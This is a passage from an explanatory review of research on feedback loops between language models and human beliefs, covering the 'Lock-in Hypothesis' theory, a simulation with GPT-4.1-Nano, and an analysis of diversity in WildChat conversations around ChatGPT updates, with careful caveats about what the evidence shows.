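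Researchers could run a cleaner test by training pairs of models with different architectures on web text collected before November 2022, and matching pairs on later text. All the models would answer two sets of questions, one with wrong answers that first appeared in model output and one with misconceptions already common in older human writing. Suppose the later pairs agreed on the wrong answers more often than the earlier pairs, by 10 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. The extra 3 points would be evidence of recursion, provided the two sets were otherwise similar. Removing AI pages from the later text and retraining the models would test this more directly, although imperfect detectors would miss some of those pages.

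### The lock-in hypothesis

People can also be part of the loop, adopting ideas from a model and repeating them in conversations that developers then use to train the next version. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this feedback can lock a population into a false belief that is hard to change with later evidence.

Their theory has one AI system and N − 1 people, who repeatedly measure some unknown quantity with random error. The system combines the people's beliefs, and each person then combines its answer with their own measurements. People treat the answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the system. Let λ₁ be the weight that the system gives to each person's confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the system's. A round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by

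(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is above 1, confidence based on old evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. The group becomes certain of a value that depends mainly on its early measurements. If it is 1 or less, the group converges on the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions are enough for lock-in.

In this theorem, "false" means only that the final value is not exactly right. The early errors of 100 people could largely cancel, leaving the group far too confident in a nearly correct value. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows, and that fact-checking and other outside sources of knowledge can counteract lock-in.

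#### Simulated people

To test whether language models would behave in this way, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with different views on a question from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Another copy of the model played an authority. In each round, the authority read everyone's beliefs and announced a combined view, and the simulated people then revised their own. Across four topics, opinions became less varied and ended near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

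The simulation shows that the proposed feedback can work in a group of language models, but the same model played every part. Some of the convergence may therefore come from that model's own opinions or its willingness to follow an authority. The participants also received no new outside evidence, which might have changed their minds. Most of the topics were matters of opinion, so the results concern lost variety rather than errors.

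#### Real conversations around model updates

Qiu and colleagues then analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They used a model to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

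Variety in these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version. This method, a regression kink design, assumes that other influences change smoothly, so a bend in the trend at the switch suggests that the switch caused it. On their main measure, variety turned downward at all three switches they could test.

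A separate analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for date, language and other factors. All six versions of the variety measure fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

Even if an update caused a drop, that would not show that recycled human beliefs were the reason. A new version can differ in its abilities, tone and refusals as well as its training data, and any of these might change what people ask. Other events could also have coincided with the switch to a new version. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

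The researchers suggest testing for feedback with randomised experiments. A chatbot company could give some users a version trained on recent conversations and others an otherwise identical version trained without them. If the first group's ideas became less varied than the second's, that would be much stronger evidence of feedback. To detect lock-in on a false belief, the researchers would also need to ask questions with known answers and check whether users still changed their minds when they saw the evidence.
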